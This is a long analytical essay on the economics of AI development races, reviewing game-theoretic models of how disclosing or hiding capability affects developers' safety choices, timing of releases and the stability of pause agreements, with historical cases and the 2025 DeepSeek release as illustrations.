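If developers could prove their capability at no cost, almost all of them would. Suppose an internal model is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100, and investors value a silent developer's model at the average. A developer whose model is worth 90 will prove it. This lowers the average for those that stay silent, which gives developers with the next best models a reason to prove theirs, and so on down the scale.

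*Discretionary Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 1983) shows that a cost of disclosure stops this process partway. If proving its model's value gives away secrets worth 10, a developer discloses only if the model is worth more than 20. Investors then value silent developers at 10 on average, which equals the value of a model worth 20 minus the lost secrets. If the secrets are worth 30, the developer discloses only if the model is worth more than 60. Silence is therefore weaker evidence of a poor model when disclosure would help rivals.

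AI developers often try to show what a model can do without explaining how they built it. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 gave test results but withheld the model's size, training method and compute, citing competition and safety. Anthropic gives the same two reasons for its redactions in the METR report. In a statement reprinted by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the missing details were commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap for going faster. Either reason alone would justify the redactions, so outsiders can't tell how much each one mattered.

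A developer may also keep quiet to avoid provoking its rivals. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic wrote that it had used the first Claude for safety research and begun deploying Claude once the gap with the best public models had narrowed. It said more generally that it did not want to speed up capability research elsewhere. This is the company's own account. By waiting, it also gave up the chance to release a chatbot before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

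Fear of being overtaken affects when a developer discloses its progress. In Hopenhayn and Squintani's model, two competitors secretly improve their innovations by random amounts at random times. Waiting to disclose costs money but may produce a more valuable innovation. Whoever discloses first ends the contest and gains an advantage, as with a patent.

If two competitors could see each other's innovations, they would disclose early. A competitor that expected its rival to disclose at a value of 8 would disclose at 7 to be first, so the rival would plan to disclose at 6, and so on. Secrecy slows this because neither competitor knows how close the other is to disclosing. In the equilibria Hopenhayn and Squintani calculate, each competitor waits until its innovation is worth more than a threshold, which falls over time.

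A competitor also learns from its rival's silence. Suppose the disclosure threshold is 8. Judging only by how long B has been working, A would give an 80 per cent chance that B's innovation is worth less than 8 and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth less than 5. Because B would have disclosed anything above 8, A can raise the second figure to 40/80, or one half. Some months later, the threshold has fallen to 7, and A would give a 40 per cent chance of less than 7 and a 10 per cent chance of less than 5, again judging only by time. Given B's silence, the chance that B is still below 5 is now 10/40, or one quarter. A has more reason to fear that B is about to disclose, so it is willing to disclose a smaller improvement itself.

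Unlike a patent, an AI release doesn't end the contest, since a rival can release its own model the next day. But if developers release models partly to be first, leaks should shorten the deployment lag and good secrecy should lengthen it. Hopenhayn and Squintani's model concerns the timing of disclosure, so it doesn't imply that secrecy slows the research itself. They also find that stronger patents can delay disclosure when research is expensive, by making it more worthwhile to wait for a better innovation.

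A developer may also want its rivals to overestimate its capabilities. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a small state that may have weapons of mass destruction and can refuse inspections. Doubt about whether it has the weapons gives it some of the protection they would, so it has less reason to acquire them. But the larger power must then decide whether to attack without knowing whether the state is armed.

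An AI company could discourage a distant rival by hinting that it had a powerful internal model, even if it had none. A close rival that believed the hint might speed up instead. Rivals have reason to discount such hints because they are easy to make. Independent testing would expose a bluff but make a true claim more convincing, so a developer with an impressive model may welcome testers.

Whether openness benefits others depends on what a developer reveals. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) expects openness about safety measures and goals to help. He is more worried about sharing source code, scientific findings and possibly capability, because this could narrow the gap between competitors just as AI becomes dangerous. A developer with a smaller lead would find it harder to use safety methods that slow it down. Disclosure laws and evaluators who work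 inside companies therefore have to make some information public and keep the rest confidential.

### A German bomb and a missile gap

Rivals can overestimate each other's hidden progress as well as miss it. In August 1939, Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that a new kind of bomb might be possible, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. The fear of a German bomb was reasonable, because German chemists had discovered nuclear fission only months before and some of the world's leading physicists still worked in Germany.

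By the summer of 1942, Germany had decided against a full-scale attempt to build an atomic bomb and was pursuing only a smaller research effort. The Allies did not learn this until more than two years later, in late 1944, when an American scientific intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing how little the Germans had achieved. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific leader, describes the discovery in *Alsos* (1947).

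The American atomic bomb project continued after news arrived that Germany had abandoned its own. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 because he had joined to counter the German threat. Most of the others had by then found further reasons to continue, including the war with Japan. AI developers that began racing because of a rival might likewise continue after learning that the rival had stopped.

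The "missile gap" of 1958 to 1961 began with an American overestimate of Soviet capability. The Soviet Union had launched the first satellite in 1957, and its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted of mass-producing missiles. American intelligence estimates projected as many as 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. Spy planes photographed only part of the country, so failing to find the missiles did not rule out their existence.

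In September 1961, American intelligence used better satellite photographs to revise its estimate of the Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers. The United States was ahead, but it still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Khrushchev's boasts had given him some of the benefits of a large arsenal for a while, but they had also helped to justify an American build-up that left the Soviet Union further behind.

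Both errors lasted because the rival's silence or boasting fitted what the Americans already feared. But underestimating a rival could have been worse, since a country that wrongly dismissed a real German bomb might have lost the war. AI developers who believe that losing the race would be disastrous face a similar imbalance, so they may act on weak evidence that a rival is ahead.

### DeepSeek in January 2025

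OpenAI hid the full reasoning of its o1 models from users, citing competitive advantage among its reasons in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). Four months later, on 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1. By DeepSeek's own figures, R1 performed about as well as o1 on tests of mathematics and coding. DeepSeek also published the model's weights and described how it trained the model.

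On 27 January, the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value. Investors feared that developers would need far fewer chips than expected, and much of the discussion centred on a figure DeepSeek had published a month earlier. Its technical report on V3, the model underlying R1, estimated the training cost at $5.576 million. The estimate assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour for 2.788 million chip-hours, equivalent to running 2,048 chips for about 57 days. The report stated that this excluded the cost of earlier research and experiments.

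Outsiders still had to guess at DeepSeek's total resources. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimated that the company had access to about 50,000 chips of the same generation. If so, the training run used only about 4 per cent of them.

The market had therefore reacted late to information that was largely public. DeepSeek had released a preview of its reasoning model in November 2024. *Potential competition in preemption games* (Bobtcheff and Mariotti, 2012) studies a more extreme case, in which a competitor's existence stays secret until it moves. It finds that competition can intensify and ease over time, and that this secrecy tends to reduce the profits competitors waste by rushing to be first. Other developers already knew DeepSeek existed, so its releases mainly changed their estimates of how close it was.

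In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Amodei argued that DeepSeek's V3 came close to American models 7 to 10 months older, and that its cost roughly fit the existing downward trend in training costs. Amodei had an interest in the question because he headed a competitor and advocated limits on chip sales to China.

Sam Altman of OpenAI called R1 impressive and promised to bring some releases forward. OpenAI released a new reasoning model, o3-mini, on 31 January, but it had already planned to release it around then. On 6 February it began showing users more of o3-mini's reasoning, which was more clearly a response to R1. OpenAI had less to protect by hiding its own method once DeepSeek had revealed one that worked.

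The DeepSeek shock evidently did not lead large companies to cut their spending. Alphabet announced on 4 February that it would invest about $75 billion in 2025, and Amazon announced about $100 billion two days later. These plans are weak evidence that DeepSeek prompted the companies to spend more, because such budgets are planned far ahead.

The published weights let outsiders check DeepSeek's capability. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of V3 and R1, dated February and March 2025, that METR ran without the company's involvement. The weights could not show what DeepSeek was building next or how far ahead its rivals' internal models were.

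The same uncertainty affects later comparisons. When DeepSeek released V4 in 2026, it described the model as three to six months behind the leading ones, according to Transformer. If DeepSeek was comparing V4 with released models, and its rivals' internal models were another three months ahead, the actual gap would have been six to nine months.

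## Cutting safety when capabilities are unknown, private or public

If the leading developers had known exactly how far behind DeepSeek was, they might have become more careful or less careful. A developer with a long lead has time for extra precautions, whereas one with a rival close behind may drop precautions to stay in front. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) examines how much care developers choose to take, rather than how fast they choose to go, and finds that more knowledge of capabilities, including a developer's own, can increase the danger.

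### Capability minus safety

In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, which it cannot change, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The losing projects add no danger.

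Capability and safety are measured on the same scale, so complete safety sets a team back as much as losing one unit of capability. A team that leads by 0.2 in capability can be 0.2 safer than its rival and still tie.

A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* is again enmity and ranges from 0 to 1. For a given level of safety *s*, winning is worth *es* more to a team than letting a rival win.

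Each team's capability is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and μ. If μ is small, the teams have similar capabilities and can easily overtake each other by taking risks. If μ is large, the gaps between them are usually too wide for that.

### When everyone's capability is public

Suppose there are two teams, A and B, and A leads by Δ. If A chooses safety *s*, B can overtake it by going just below *s* − Δ. B would then win and get about *s* − Δ. If B lets A win, B gets (1 − *e*)*s*. B has no reason to overtake as long as

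*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which means *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

A therefore chooses safety of Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is above 1. Any higher level would tempt B to undercut it, and a lower one would add danger without benefiting A.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, A's safety is 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. B would have to cut its safety to 0.2 to catch up, which would give it a payoff of 0.2, the same as it gets by letting A win (0.5 × 0.4). If A had chosen 0.5, B could have won with safety of almost 0.3, for a payoff of almost 0.3 rather than the 0.25 it would get by losing.

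At the same enmity, a lead of 0.5 makes A completely safe, while a lead of 0.05 leaves a 90 per cent chance of disaster. Lower enmity helps as much as a longer lead. If enmity were 0.2, A could be completely safe with its lead of 0.2.

A would also win if both teams took every precaution, so cutting safety doesn't change the winner. With complete safety, A would get 1 and B would get 0.5, instead of the 0.4 and 0.2 they get in equilibrium. They can't rely on each other to choose complete safety, because if A did, B could cut its own safety to just under 0.8, win, and get almost 0.8.

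### When capability is private or unknown

In the private condition, each team knows its own capability but not its rival's. A team with capability *x* beats a single rival with probability *x*/μ, so cutting safety by a small amount ε adds ε*x*/μ to the danger it faces. The cut also lets it beat a rival that is slightly more capable. When these effects balance, the team's safety is *x*/(1 + *e*), up to 1. Weak teams cut safety the most, because they are likely to lose otherwise and will face the extra danger only if they win.

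In the unknown condition, teams don't know their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the position of AI researchers in 2013, who knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Every team chooses the same safety level. With two teams, cutting safety by ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth *es* more than losing. The cut also lowers the team's expected payoff by ε/2, because it has an even chance of winning and bearing the extra danger. The gain and loss balance when *es*/μ = 1/2, so *s* = μ/(2*e*).

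For *n* teams, write *K* for 1 + *e*(*n* − 1). The results are then:

| What teams know | Winner's safety, up to 1 | Chance of disaster if μ is small | Chance of disaster if μ is large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | μ/*en* | 1 − μ/*en* (μ < *en*) | 0 |
| Their own | *x*/*K* | 1 − *n*μ/((*n* + 1)*K*) (μ < *K*) | *K*ⁿ/((*n* + 1)μⁿ) |
| Everyone's | Δ/*e* | 1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) (μ < *e*) | 1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) + (μ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)μⁿ) |

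In the public condition, Δ is the gap between the two most capable teams. With two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | μ | Unknown | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Risk is lowest in every row when capabilities are unknown. Making private capabilities public lowers the risk in the first row and raises it in the second and fourth.

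Making capabilities public tends to lower a strong winner's safety and raise a weak winner's. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and A wins with a capability of 1.5. If capabilities are private, A takes every precaution. If they are public and B's capability is 1.4, A cuts its safety to 0.2. If A instead wins with a capability of only 0.6, its safety is 0.4 in private but averages 0.58 in public, because A can often see that B is too far behind to threaten it. Strong winners are more common when μ is large, so publicity then does more harm than good. At enmity of 0.5, this happens when μ exceeds about 1.67.

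### More teams

Adding teams always increases the danger in the public condition, because the best two are likely to be closer together. The private condition is less straightforward, as these chances of disaster at enmity of 0.5 show:

| | 2 teams, μ = 1 | 5 teams, μ = 1 | 2 teams, μ = 5 | 5 teams, μ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Private | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Public | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

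When capabilities are private, only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. If μ is large, this outweighs the added risk from more competition. Armstrong and colleagues still recommend merging teams in most situations. Splitting teams up would help only in rare cases, and only if the new teams forgot what they knew about each other's capabilities.

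Armstrong and colleagues also suggest reducing enmity through joint projects, shared technology or common aims. Bova and colleagues' windfall clause does this by giving losers a share of the winnings. Keeping developers ignorant of their own capability would be harder, because a developer that tests its models inevitably learns something about it. The practical choice is therefore between the private and public conditions. Armstrong and colleagues would encourage sharing when enmity and μ are low and secrecy when they are higher, but they warn that secrecy can damage the trust that an agreement needs.

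### When luck can decide the winner

The highest score always wins in this model, so a tiny cut in safety can decide the race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, give the weaker side a chance. Two states compete to build a dangerous military technology, such as a powerful AI system. They have the same payoffs and the same trade-off as Armstrong's teams, but a state whose performance (capability minus safety) is ahead by *d* wins with probability

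1/(1 + exp(−*md*)).

The number *m* measures how decisive the race is. At *m* = 0, each state has an even chance of winning whatever it does. A state with a performance lead of 0.2 wins 73 per cent of the time if *m* is 5 and 88 per cent if *m* is 10. As *m* grows without limit, luck stops mattering and the model becomes Armstrong's.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low when researchers are still looking for a method that works, and high when a new technology is a version of an existing one. If so, AI developers face a more decisive race when they scale up a familiar method than when they search for a new one.

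Luck makes cutting safety less attractive because it reduces the advantage that cutting safety gives. The table shows the model's solution for the earlier example, in which capabilities are public, the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5.

| Decisiveness | Leader's safety | Follower's safety | Leader wins | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 60% | 15% |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 69% | 51% |
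| No luck | 0.40 | 0.20 | 100% | 60% |

The most dangerous case is when two states are equally capable and know it. If either state cuts its safety *s* by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by *m*ε/4, where *m* is decisiveness. Winning is worth *es* more than losing, where *e* is enmity, but the added danger lowers the state's expected payoff by ε/2. Each state therefore chooses safety of 2/*me*, up to a maximum of 1. At enmity of 0.8, each chooses complete safety if decisiveness is 2.5 or less, but safety of only 0.25 if decisiveness is 10.

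When neither state knows its own capability, both choose safety of

*s* = μ/(2*e*[*F*(μ) − *F*(0)]), up to 1.

*F*(*c*) is the probability that a randomly drawn capability, plus a random amount for luck, falls below *c*. Without luck, the square bracket equals 1 and the formula is the same as Armstrong's. More luck makes the bracket smaller and the states safer.

When each state knows only its own capability *x*, the paper's formula is

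*s*(*x*) = ∫*F*(*c*)^*e* d*c* / *F*(*x*)^*e*, up to 1,

where *e* is still enmity and the integral runs from minus infinity to *x*. As in Armstrong's model, more capable states are safer.

### Which effect of publicity is stronger

Revealing capabilities has two opposing effects in both papers. States compete less when they discover a wide gap, because the follower has little chance of catching up, but they cut safety to get ahead when they discover that they are close.

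Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is stronger in races with a lot of luck and the second in highly decisive races. When μ is 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, they find that public capabilities are safer than private ones below a decisiveness of 6 and more dangerous above it. At a decisiveness of 6, a performance lead of 0.2 wins 77 per cent of the time.

They explain the change by considering how a little luck affects a highly decisive race. In the public case, the riskiest states are nearly level, and each relies on a very small advantage. A little luck makes that advantage much less reliable, so both quickly become more careful. In the private case, the winner is usually well ahead of the loser without knowing it. A little luck hardly changes the winner's chance of winning, so it has less reason to become more careful.

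The figure of 6 is doubtful, however, because the formula for private capabilities does not quite fit the rules of the game. If two states are certain to have the same capability, neither has anything to reveal, so the private and public cases should give the same answer. But with enmity of 1 and decisiveness of 4, public capabilities lead to safety of 0.5, while the private formula gives about 0.35, probably because it adds luck to capability, whereas in the game luck acts on performance. At least in this case, the formula overstates the danger of secrecy, so publicity may help less in moderately decisive races than Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude.

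Armstrong's formulas do not have this problem, and they also show that publicity can reduce risk. Without luck, public capabilities are more dangerous than private ones if

μ > ((1 + *e*)² + *e*²)/3*e*,

provided μ is at least 1 + *e*. The published version of Emery-Xu and colleagues' paper has a cube in place of the first square, but Armstrong's formulas give a square.

The two papers agree that a race is at least as safe when developers know nobody's capability as when each knows only its own, and that enmity makes the race more dangerous whatever developers know. They differ on when making capabilities public helps. In Armstrong's model, it depends on enmity, the spread of capabilities and the number of teams. Emery-Xu and colleagues add decisiveness but consider only two states. They conclude that disclosure is best early in research and secrecy near the end. That policy would be hard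 to follow, because a developer cannot take back what it has already disclosed.

### When the loser can cause harm too

A losing developer may also run dangerous experiments before the race ends. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for this by making the chance of avoiding disaster a weighted average of the winner's safety and the loser's. Giving the loser more weight makes the race more dangerous in all three conditions, because each state gets less protection from its own precautions while cutting them still improves its chance of winning.

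Suppose there is no luck, neither state knows its capability, μ is 1.44 and enmity is 0.9. If only the winner's safety counts, both states choose a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster is 20 per cent. If both states' safety counts equally, they choose 0.44, and the chance rises to 56 per cent.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a state that fears disaster also lowers its own safety when it faces a rival that fears disaster less. They apply this finding to democracies facing autocracies.

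Both papers also assume that safety measures have a known effect and reduce performance at a fixed rate. In their August 2023 preprint, Emery-Xu and colleagues call this restrictive and suggest that risk-averse states would invest less in safety if they were unsure that it worked. AI developers are often unsure, and some precautions may reduce performance very little while others reduce it a lot.

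### Four historical races

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare their predictions with four cases:

| | Small gap with a capable leader | Large gap with a capable leader |
|---|---|---|
| **Private capabilities** | South African nuclear weapons: low risk | Intercontinental missiles: high risk |
| **Public capabilities** | Space race: high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

The space race is an example of two close rivals whose capabilities became public. Before October 1957, the United States underestimated Soviet progress and gave its satellite programme low priority. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, President Eisenhower made the programme urgent, and the first American satellite followed in January 1958. South Africa, by contrast, secretly built its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990 without setting off a race.

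Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states such as Argentina and Brazil could see that they were far behind the nuclear powers and did not race to catch up. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that, in the case of the "missile gap", honest Soviet disclosure might have prevented the American missile build-up.

These cases are weak evidence for the model. Most show how hard states competed rather than how much safety they gave up. The treaty also offered its members help with civilian nuclear technology, and states that broke it risked retaliation, so members had reasons for restraint besides the size of the gap. In the missile race, the Americans were mistaken about their rival, whereas states in the model have correct beliefs about how capabilities are distributed.

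The first atomic bomb fits the account of decisiveness better. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the uncertainty had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast how long the work would take, and it greatly increased its spending. It later went ahead with the first test although the physicist Edward Teller still worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. But the United States had also entered the Second World War by 1942, which would have made it hurry anyway.

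### One choice and no reply

In both papers, each side chooses its safety level once and cannot change it after seeing what the other has done, even when capabilities are public. Armstrong and colleagues defend their equilibrium by describing teams that cut safety a little at a time in response to each other. But teams that could see and respond to each other's cuts might also use that ability to prevent them.

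If the two teams in the earlier example, with a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, agree on complete safety, A gets 1 and B gets 0.5. If B secretly cuts its safety to just under 0.8 and A doesn't find out in time, B wins and gets almost 0.8. If A does find out in time, it also abandons the agreement, and they fall back to the equilibrium in which B gets 0.2. B therefore keeps the agreement if it thinks A has at least an even chance of finding out in time.

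Developer A would need to know about developer B's safety work as well as its capability. In both papers, "public information" covers only capability. A developer could publish every test score and still skip precautions without being seen, so publishing scores and opening safety work to inspection could have opposite effects on the race. Knowing a rival's capability matters more when developers choose how fast to advance, and Fudenberg and Koh find that hiding capability makes pacing harder to sustain.

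In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, people playing a race game were more likely to choose the unsafe option just after their opponent had chosen it. Players who had fallen behind also tended to choose it more often. The researchers looked for these patterns after their planned tests had found no effect, so the patterns need confirming. They suggest that letting players respond to each other can spread unsafe choices as well as discourage them.

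AI developers also plan for what they may learn about their rivals. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework, quoted in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025), has a clause about another developer building or releasing a system with "High or Critical capability". The clause makes sense only if OpenAI's safeguards can change.

Treating safety as a single choice is more realistic near the end of a race, when developers may not have time to change course. If a precaution takes six months to put in place and a rival will finish in three, a developer that has neglected it cannot add it in time. Developers that release a new model every few months have more chances to adjust, provided they learn what their rivals are doing soon enough.

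## Hidden progress as a delay before rivals can respond

When two developers both hold back, the threat of a renewed race keeps each from speeding up. Secrecy weakens that threat by delaying the rival's response. The longer a developer can speed up unseen, the larger its lead when the rival responds, and the more it gains from breaking the arrangement.

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, with payoffs earned every year, each developer earns 3 a year while both hold back. A developer that races alone earns 4 a year until its rival notices and races too, after which each earns 2. Compared with continued restraint, the breach gains the developer 1 a year during the lag and loses it 1 a year afterwards. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, the breach leaves the developer better off only if it stays hidden for more than about seven years. If the race could also end at any moment,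 after one year on average, with nothing more to earn once it does, that threshold falls to between seven and eight months, which is within the range of real deployment lags.

### Racing before the new models appear

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh add a deployment lag to their model of two developers who each see everything the other does. Each new capability stays inside the company for a fixed time *L* before it earns money, adds to the danger and becomes visible to the rival.

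Suppose two developers are both pacing, and one of them, A, begins to race at date 0. Its rival notices nothing until date *L*, when A releases the first models it built at the higher speed. The rival then races too, but its faster progress reaches customers only at date 2*L*. Between *L* and 2*L*, A's released models improve at speed 1 and the rival's at speed *g*, so A gains a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*. After that both improve at speed 1, and the rival never closes the gap.

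A's choices from date 0 cannot affect its profits before date *L*, so the comparison starts there. For each unit of profit A is earning at that date, racing in secret is worth

*B*(*L*) = ∫e^(−(*r* − α + β*g*)*s* − Λ(*s*)) d*s* + e^(β(1 − *g*)*L*) ∫e^(−(*r* − α + β)*s* − Λ(*s*)) d*s*.

The first integral, from 0 to *L*, covers the time in which A pulls ahead. The second, from *L* to infinity, covers the open race that follows, and the factor in front of it is the extra profit that A's lead brings. As before, α is the growth in profit from a developer's own racing, β is the loss from its rival's, and *r* is the discount rate. Λ(*s*) is the hazard added up over the first *s* units of time.

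With the numbers used earlier (α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3, *g* = 1/2 and a constant hazard of 0.9), the formula becomes

*B*(*L*) = 0.4167 − 0.0718e^(−2.4*L*).

| Deployment lag | A's eventual lead | Value of racing in secret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.345 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.377 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.395 |
| 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.410 |

Pacing is worth 0.400, so it can be sustained only if the lag is at most about 0.61. At that lag, A's lead raises its profit about 36 per cent above what it would be if the rival had stayed level, just enough to offset the danger of the race.

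The effect of secrecy depends on the hazard, and the cutoffs are the same as under full visibility, 0.5 and 1 in this example:

| Constant hazard | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 0.99 | 1.5 |
| 1 or more | Any |

Below the lower cutoff, openness cannot help, because developers would not keep pacing even if they could see each other perfectly. At or above the upper cutoff, a developer would rather pace than race past the threshold alone, even if its rival never responded. At a hazard of 1.2, for example, racing that stayed secret forever would be worth only 0.370. Secrecy therefore determines the outcome only between the cutoffs, where pacing depends on the threat of a response. For hazards that grow with distance from the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh prove the result between the cutoffs only when the hazard always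 stays below the upper cutoff.

The threat to race in response remains credible when progress is hidden. A developer that catches its rival racing does not know how much further the rival has advanced since. In the example, racing is at least as good a response as holding back, however much progress the rival is hiding, because giving up one unit of capability lowers the logarithm of the developer's profit by 2 and reduces the accumulated hazard by at most 1.8.

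It is also an equilibrium for both developers to race, whatever the lag or hazard, because a developer that starts level with its rival and slows down alone still faces the full danger. Under full visibility, a high hazard ruled out permanent racing, but there Fudenberg and Koh applied a stricter test that also covered what a developer would do if it found itself ahead. For the deployment lag they use Nash equilibrium, which doesn't include this check.

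Assuming that a secret lead lasts forever makes cheating look more attractive than it might be in practice. If the rival could copy A's methods and catch up by the time its own response reached customers, the longest tolerable lag in the example would rise from 0.61 to about 1.06.

These lags don't correspond to a definite number of months. If one unit of time is 30 years, as before, 0.61 units is about 18 years, far longer than any known deployment lag. But a developer racing at full speed would then raise its profit by only about 7 per cent a year if its rival stood still, which is much too slow for the AI industry. The example shows that a limit exists, but not whether a six-month lag is below it.

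Fudenberg and Koh conclude that developers could gain by committing to reveal internal progress before release, for instance to evaluators who work inside the company. A developer would have to make this commitment before it starts racing in secret, because after that it would prefer to keep its progress hidden.

### A response window in months

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies a similar problem in calendar time. Two countries pause capability research, and the one that is behind secretly resumes. The leader stays safely ahead only if it can discover this and restart its own programme in less time than the follower needs to reach the leader's frozen capability.

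In Gan's scenario, the follower starts six months behind but would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. The follower at first gets 81 per cent of its progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader, and this source runs out as the gap closes. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the later a country starts cheating, the less time it needs to catch up.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Longest average time to discovery that still deters cheating (months) |
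|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 31 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 22 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 15 |

The last column is calculated from the payoffs Gan assumes, on the assumption that restarting takes no time. The follower gets 2.5 from keeping the agreement, 3.2 from a secret advance that succeeds, and 1.0 from one that the leader discovers in time. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of timely discovery reaches (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or 32 per cent. If discovery is equally likely at every moment, the chance of discovery within a 12-month window is 32 per cent when the average wait for discovery is 31 months.

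Slow and unreliable detection can therefore be enough to deter cheating, although a follower that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. The same inspection standard can also become inadequate as the pause goes on. At the start, an inspector who took ten months to detect cheating would be soon enough, but a follower that began cheating in month 12 would overtake the leader 8.6 months later, before the inspector found out.

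The delay is shorter between rivals with similar resources. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The leading AI companies are probably closer to this case than to Gan's leader and follower.

These time estimates come from a scenario, not measurement. Gan takes the initial lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgments, and says there is no evidence to guide the values behind the payoffs. Gan also assumes that overtaking the paused leader is decisive. In the scenario, though, a leader that waited out a full 36-month pause while the follower cheated from the start would lose its lead but still be first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field. The follower would gain only if it could use its temporary lead before then.

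### Stopping without the rival knowing

Delayed news also discourages a developer from being the first to stop. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, each developer can stop permanently, but its rival learns of this only after a random delay. News arrives at rate ω, so the average delay is 1/ω. Until the news arrives, the rival can't tell whether the developer has stopped or is still racing.

In their main example, the hazard λ is constant and greater than α, the proportional gain from a developer's own progress. With perfect visibility, both developers would therefore stop immediately. For each unit of current profit, the race value, which a developer gets if both race forever, is

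1/(*r* + λ − α + β).

If a developer stops and its rival never finds out, its profit shrinks at rate β while the danger continues. Its payoff is then *V*₀ = 1/(*r* + λ + β). If the news can arrive, the stop value is

*V*₀ + ω(1/*r* − *V*₀)/(ω + *r* + λ + β).

The added term is the gain from the rival stopping, reduced because profit may shrink or a disaster may occur before then. Once the rival has stopped, each remaining unit of profit is safe and worth 1/*r*.

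Fudenberg and Koh set *r* = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, which makes the race value 1.18.

| Average delay before the rival learns of the stop | Value of stopping first |
|---|---|
| The rival never learns | 0.74 |
| 30 | 0.96 |
| 15 | 1.18 |
| 4 | 2.19 |
| 1 | 4.68 |
| No delay | 10 |

Stopping first and racing forever are worth the same when the news rate is

*r*α/(λ − α + β),

which is 1/15 here. If news travels more slowly than that, a developer that expects its rival to race until it hears of a stop does better to race as well. The rival reasons in the same way, so neither ever stops and a disaster is certain to come eventually. Each gets 1.18, although both would get 10 by stopping together. Slow news doesn't make this outcome inevitable, because the two could still both stop at the start, each expecting the other to do so.

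The critical rate is low in this example because a safe future is worth much more than the race. At a rate of 1/15, the news has only a one in 16 chance of arriving before disaster would strike, but that is enough to make stopping as good as racing. If the hazard were 2 instead of 1, the longest average delay developers could tolerate would rise from 15 to 35. If they discounted the future at 0.2 instead of 0.1, it would fall to 7.5, because they would care less about the safe profits after the rival stops.

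These delays aren't forecasts either. If one unit of time is a year, the discount rate is a realistic 10 per cent, but the hazard rate implies a 63 per cent chance of disaster in the first year of racing. The numbers also violate Fudenberg and Koh's condition for the example that *r* must exceed α − β, though the values above do not depend on that condition.

When news travels faster than the critical rate, every equilibrium in this example ends with both developers stopping, but they may not stop immediately. Each would prefer the other to stop first, because the one that stops second gains ground until the news arrives. Economists call this a war of attrition.

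When the average delay is short, a developer gains little by holding out for its rival to stop first. If the average delay is 0.01, stopping second is worth about 0.07 more than stopping first. Each developer loses about as much when both race for another 0.01 units of time, so a long wait would lose more than it could gain. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the expected overshoot (how far the frontier goes beyond the point where the two developers would have stopped under perfect visibility) shrinks roughly in proportion to the average delay.

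Their general guarantee is loose, however. With these numbers, it applies only when the average delay is below about 0.054. At a delay of 0.01, it limits the expected overshoot to 0.18 units of time, which would still allow up to about a 16 per cent chance of disaster. The actual overshoot may be much smaller.

A developer that has stopped and wants its rival to stop too has a strong incentive to prove it, and could invite inspectors to confirm it. This makes a hidden stop an easier problem to solve than a hidden acceleration, provided that inspectors can tell whether training has halted or moved elsewhere.

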